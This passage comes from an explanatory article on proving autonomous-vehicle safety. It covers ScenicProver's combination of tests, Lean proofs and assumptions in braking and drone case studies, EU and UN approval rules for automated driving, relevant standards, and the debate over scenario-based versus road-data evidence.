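| Radar | The car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide | The distance is correct to within 0.1 m | Assumed |
| Laser sensor | There is no rain or snow | The distance is correct to within 0.1 m | Assumed |
| Median filter | None | The output is the middle one of three readings | Proof |
| Controller | None | The car brakes fully if the estimated distance is too short | Proof |
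| Brakes | None | Full braking reduces the speed by a set amount per time step | Assumed for at least 99 percent of runs |

The third reading comes from a camera system, which has no guarantee.

ScenicProver accepts tests, proofs and assumptions as evidence that a contract holds. Tests give a lower limit on how often it holds, calculated with a Clopper-Pearson interval. A proof in Lean 4, a language whose proofs a computer can check, shows that it always holds. An assumption gets whatever probability the engineer enters, justified by something like a manufacturer's guarantee. ScenicProver generates the theorem from the contract and Lean checks the proof, so it does not matter who wrote the proof. Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for the braking system by hand, which took a long time. Claude Code wrote the proofs for a second example, a drone, in a few minutes.

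If A is false, the contract counts as satisfied whatever the component does. Readers of a safety case therefore need to check the assumptions as well as the percentage. In the braking example, the overall contract assumes the car starts from a standstill, so the result does not cover a car already moving when the scenario begins.

To combine two contracts, suppose that one holds with probability at least p1 and the other with probability at least p2. They fail with probability at most 1 − p1 and 1 − p2. The chance that at least one of them fails cannot be more than the sum of these, so both hold with probability at least

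1 − (1 − p1) − (1 − p2) = p1 + p2 − 1

If the two pieces of evidence have confidence c1 and c2, the result has confidence c1 × c2.

In the braking example, the perception system was accurate in at least 95.59 percent of runs, and the brakes worked as specified in at least 99 percent, each with 99.9 percent confidence. Both components therefore meet their contracts in at least 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59 percent of runs, with a confidence of 0.999 × 0.999, or 99.8 percent. A Lean proof shows that the car keeps its distance whenever all the components meet their contracts.

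The contracts' possible failure rates add up as the number of components grows. If ten contracts each hold at least 99 percent of the time, all ten are guaranteed to hold at once only 90 percent of the time.

The formula for p1 and p2 is valid even if the failures are related, for example because heavy rain affects both the sensors and the brakes. Multiplying the confidences, however, requires independent evidence, which Vin and colleagues assume throughout. At these levels the assumption matters little, since without it the confidence would still be at least 99.9 + 99.9 − 100 = 99.8 percent. It is more dangerous if the tests of two components share a mistake, such as an unrealistic model of rain, because both limits may then be wrong for real roads and the calculated confidence will not reflect the error.

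### The braking and drone results

ScenicProver gets better bounds by not testing what the engineer can prove. When the car ahead is wide and the weather is clear, the radar and the laser are both correct to within 0.1 m. The middle of the radar, laser and camera readings must then be correct to within 0.1 m, however wrong the camera is. These conditions held in 35 percent of the scenes. ScenicProver counted those scenes as passes and used the whole testing budget on the other 65 percent.

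The table shows the bounds after eight hours of testing.

| System | What the tests covered | Succeeds in at least | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | All conditions | 91.55% | 99.8% |
| Braking | Only conditions without sensor guarantees | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | All conditions | 99.61% | 99.9% |
| Drone | Only conditions outside the guarantees | 99.81% | 99.9% |

Vin and colleagues report that for the braking system, 15 minutes of testing with the sensor guarantees gave a better bound than eight hours of testing the system as a whole. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. According to the safety cases in their appendix, both sets of tests measured the perception system's accuracy. A run failed if the distance estimate was ever off by more than 0.1 m, even if the car stayed well clear of the one ahead. Testing directly whether the car stayed more than 5 m away might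 have given a much higher figure than the 91.55 percent from the eight hours of testing.

The drone comparison is fairer because its baseline tested the whole drone against the actual requirement. The drone had to fly along a wall in the wind, stay more than 1 m from the wall and the floor, and move closer whenever it was too far away. Its guarantees applied in the 53 percent of scenes with good satellite reception and limited wind. All 1,752 baseline runs passed. With the guarantees, 1,738 simulated runs passed and another 1,980 scenes counted as passes without simulation. This halved the upper limit on the failure rate, from 0.39 to 0.19 percent.

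The improvement depends on the guarantees being completely reliable. If the engineer could show only that they hold in 99 percent of the scenes they cover, the bound would be about 0.53 × 99 + 0.47 × 99.6 = 99.3 percent, which is worse than the bound from testing the whole drone. Neither case study included a real perception network. The simulated sensors added an error to the true distance or position, so the researchers could make the guarantees true by design.

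### From a simulated bound to a real one

Vin and colleagues state that their guarantees cover only the simulated system and leave the sim-to-real gap to future work. Their rule for combining evidence shows how much physical testing would be needed to extend the guarantees to the physical system.

Suppose an engineer flies the real drone in 99 randomly drawn configurations, and it never fails in one that it passed in simulation. With 95 percent confidence, the drone passes in simulation but fails in reality in at most 3 percent of configurations. Adding the simulated limit of 0.19 percent gives a real failure rate of at most 3.19 percent. But if all 99 real flights succeed, they support a limit of 3 percent without any simulation.

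Millions of simulated passes therefore cannot replace physical tests as evidence of a real failure rate. Simulation can still show where to test and whether a new version has become worse. It would also reduce the number of physical tests needed if the measured agreement between simulator and drone held for later versions. That assumption needs checking for a learned component, because a retrained network may respond differently to simulated images.

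### What European law requires

In the European Union, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. For fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) combines a minimum set of scenarios with an assessment of the manufacturer's own safety argument.

The minimum set includes turning across traffic, emergency braking, and entering and leaving a motorway. Some scenarios come with exact limits. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is above

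v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed and β is the braking deceleration, set at 6 m/s² for most vehicles. The reaction time ρ is 0.1 s, and τ, the time to reach full braking, is 0.3 s. For a difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 10/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.08 s, or a gap of 10.8 m. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 s before it cut in. An engineer can use a limit like this to separate failures that count against the car from crashes that the law treats as potentially unavoidable.

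The vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, as long as the vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

The manufacturer defines the ODD and has to generate further scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations in it. The regulation describes two sources for these scenarios, recorded data and expert knowledge. Manufacturers must support the parameter values they choose with evidence such as crash data, and they should not limit the ranges for critical scenarios to values already in databases. A parking program that stops at 20 degrees because nobody has recorded a car at 25 degrees would not follow this principle.

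Manufacturers may use simulation results, but the authority assesses the credibility of the simulation tools. The application has to include the uncertainty of the results. The authority also checks the manufacturer's safety argument through selected tests and spot checks. Even after approval, the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's lifetime.

The manufacturer also sets the acceptable level of risk and has to justify it. The European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. To demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence from driving data alone, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving ten hours a day would take five and a half years to accumulate those hours, and its software would have to stay the same throughout. In practice, the safety argument has to combine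 many kinds of evidence.

The figure of 1,500 is also the EU's yearly limit on registrations of one vehicle type under the current small-series scheme. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift this limit for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself. It caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid colliding with anything in its path. In one test, the authority places an object in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve and at the bottom of a ramp. The object represents the smallest road user that the manufacturer says the system can detect and react to, so the test provides no evidence about anything smaller.

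### The new UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum voted on identical rules under two agreements. Countries in the older agreement accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under the other agreement, which doesn't provide for this.

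UN Regulation 185, the version for the older agreement, is not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

The UN rules require less fixed testing than the EU's. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page of UN meeting records, reports that the UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that regulators will audit how well the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

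According to the paragraphs quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, the manufacturer has to explain how it generates and selects scenarios, and which metrics and targets it uses to decide that coverage of the ODD is reasonable. The authority then considers the results of virtual, track and road tests together. Because the manufacturer proposes the metric, it could choose wide bins and reach 100 percent coverage with few tests. An assessor therefore has to examine the bins as well as the percentage.

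Simulator validation is less settled. A June 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools. GlobalAutoRegs also lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the open issues in a separate discussion about replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other vehicle regulations. A follow-up group on automated driving is due to discuss the safety-case provisions in The Hague from 7 December 2026, according to the agenda on GlobalAutoRegs.

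### Standards for cars and aircraft

Standards are usually voluntary, but companies use them to structure a safety case. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in low sun. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The loop is good at reducing hazards in known scenarios. A search can also find unknown hazards, but only among the situations the scenario program can generate.

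ISO 34502 describes a process for scenario-based safety evaluation. BSI's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the British edition, applies only to limited-access highways and leaves out misuse, cybersecurity and the way people interact with the system, so a robotaxi company cannot cite it as a complete method for city streets. The related standard ISO 34503 provides a common format for describing an ODD, which helps an assessor compare the conditions a company claims with those it tested.

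UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It lists topics that the argument has to address but does not require a particular failure rate or a fixed set of road tests. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including the data used to develop it and monitoring after release. Generated training images in the loop therefore need the same scrutiny as recorded ones. A company should be able to say which program produced them, with which default values, and what the images leave out.

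In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define an ODD for the learned component itself and to show that the training and test data represent it. ACT, the centreline tracker that NASA analysed (a different system from Boeing's TaxiNet), was trained on images of the runway at 9 am. Checking those images against an ODD that included afternoons could have revealed the gap before anyone ran a simulation. The guidance covers only networks that stop learning before approval, so it does not apply to an aircraft that retrains itself in service.

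### Changes after approval

Retraining changes a network's weights and therefore changes the software that the authority approved. Under the EU regulation, the software needs an identification number or a declared list of versions, and the vehicle's records of events such as collisions must show which version was running. Manufacturers must also comply with UN Regulation 156, which requires them to assess whether an update affects an approved system.

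Engineers who know which version was tested must still decide how much to retest after a change. Statistically, a failure-rate limit applies only to the version whose tests produced it, so a new version needs its own tests. Vin and colleagues argue that dividing a system into components reduces this work, because engineers need to retest only the components that changed.

Reusing evidence about an unchanged component is safest when the evidence is a proof. If the median filter has not changed, its proof remains valid whatever happens to the camera network. Test results are less likely to carry over. The perception system's bound came from drives with a particular controller, and a new controller that brakes later would bring the car closer to other vehicles and change what the sensors detect. An engineer who replaces the controller may therefore need to retest the unchanged perception system.

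A safety case can record what each claim depends on. ScenicProver's output identifies the scenario file, the number of runs, and which contracts depend on tests, proofs or assumptions. After an update, the engineer can trace which claims are no longer supported. If the update adds a new neighbourhood to the ODD, the claims about coverage and the simulator need new evidence too.

### The dispute over approval by scenario

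Supporters of scenario-based approval value evidence that others can repeat. An authority can run the same configuration before and after an update, or on two companies' cars, and can include situations too dangerous to stage on a road. Regulation 185 also requires real-world test results as part of the combined evidence. Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, quotes the paragraphs containing this requirement but overstates them when it claims that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation.

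Critics reply that the most dangerous situations may be ones that nobody thought to describe. No finite list of scenarios can rule this out. Waymo's recalls support this objection less than they might seem to, because stopped school buses and construction zones are familiar parts of American roads, and the EU regulation lists road works among the things a vehicle has to handle. A scenario list could easily have included both. But it could still have missed the detail that mattered, such as a car that stops for the bus and then sets off again.

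A narrower ODD makes unknown situations easier to manage. A car park, unlike a city, has walls, a low speed limit and few kinds of road user, and an operator can close it to anything unusual. The vehicle can also stop when it detects conditions outside its ODD, but it may fail to detect a situation that its designers did not foresee.

A second objection is that companies will tune their systems to the test. The EU's limits for pedestrians are public, so a company could generate thousands of training images of people crossing at 5 km/h and neglect joggers. This could happen without dishonesty, since engineers naturally work on the failures they measure.

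Fresh configurations prevent a company from memorising individual tests, and regulators can also choose scenarios themselves. According to a European Commission proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UN regulation lets assessors base their confirmatory tests on the vehicle's ODD and the claims in its safety case. For valet parking, EU authorities can demand additional scenarios. But if the assessor uses the company's scenario program and simulator, the new tests will have the same gaps. An independent team should write at least some of the programs, as the Berkeley researchers did for Boeing's TaxiNet.

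Only road data can show how a system performs among real people, in situations that occur as often as they really do, and the loop cannot replace it. But road data on rare harms accumulates slowly, as the 30 million hours for the EU's indicative target show, and an update can make older data less relevant. Relying on road data alone would also expose the public to a system before anyone had checked its behaviour in foreseeable emergencies.

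The UN rules require both tests before approval and monitoring afterwards, so the practical disagreement is about how much a company should be allowed to do on the basis of each. In a car park, a list of scenarios can come close to covering the ODD, so test results can provide most of the evidence in the safety case. In a city, good scenario results justify a small supervised fleet, but decisions to expand it or remove its safety drivers should depend on how it performs on the road.
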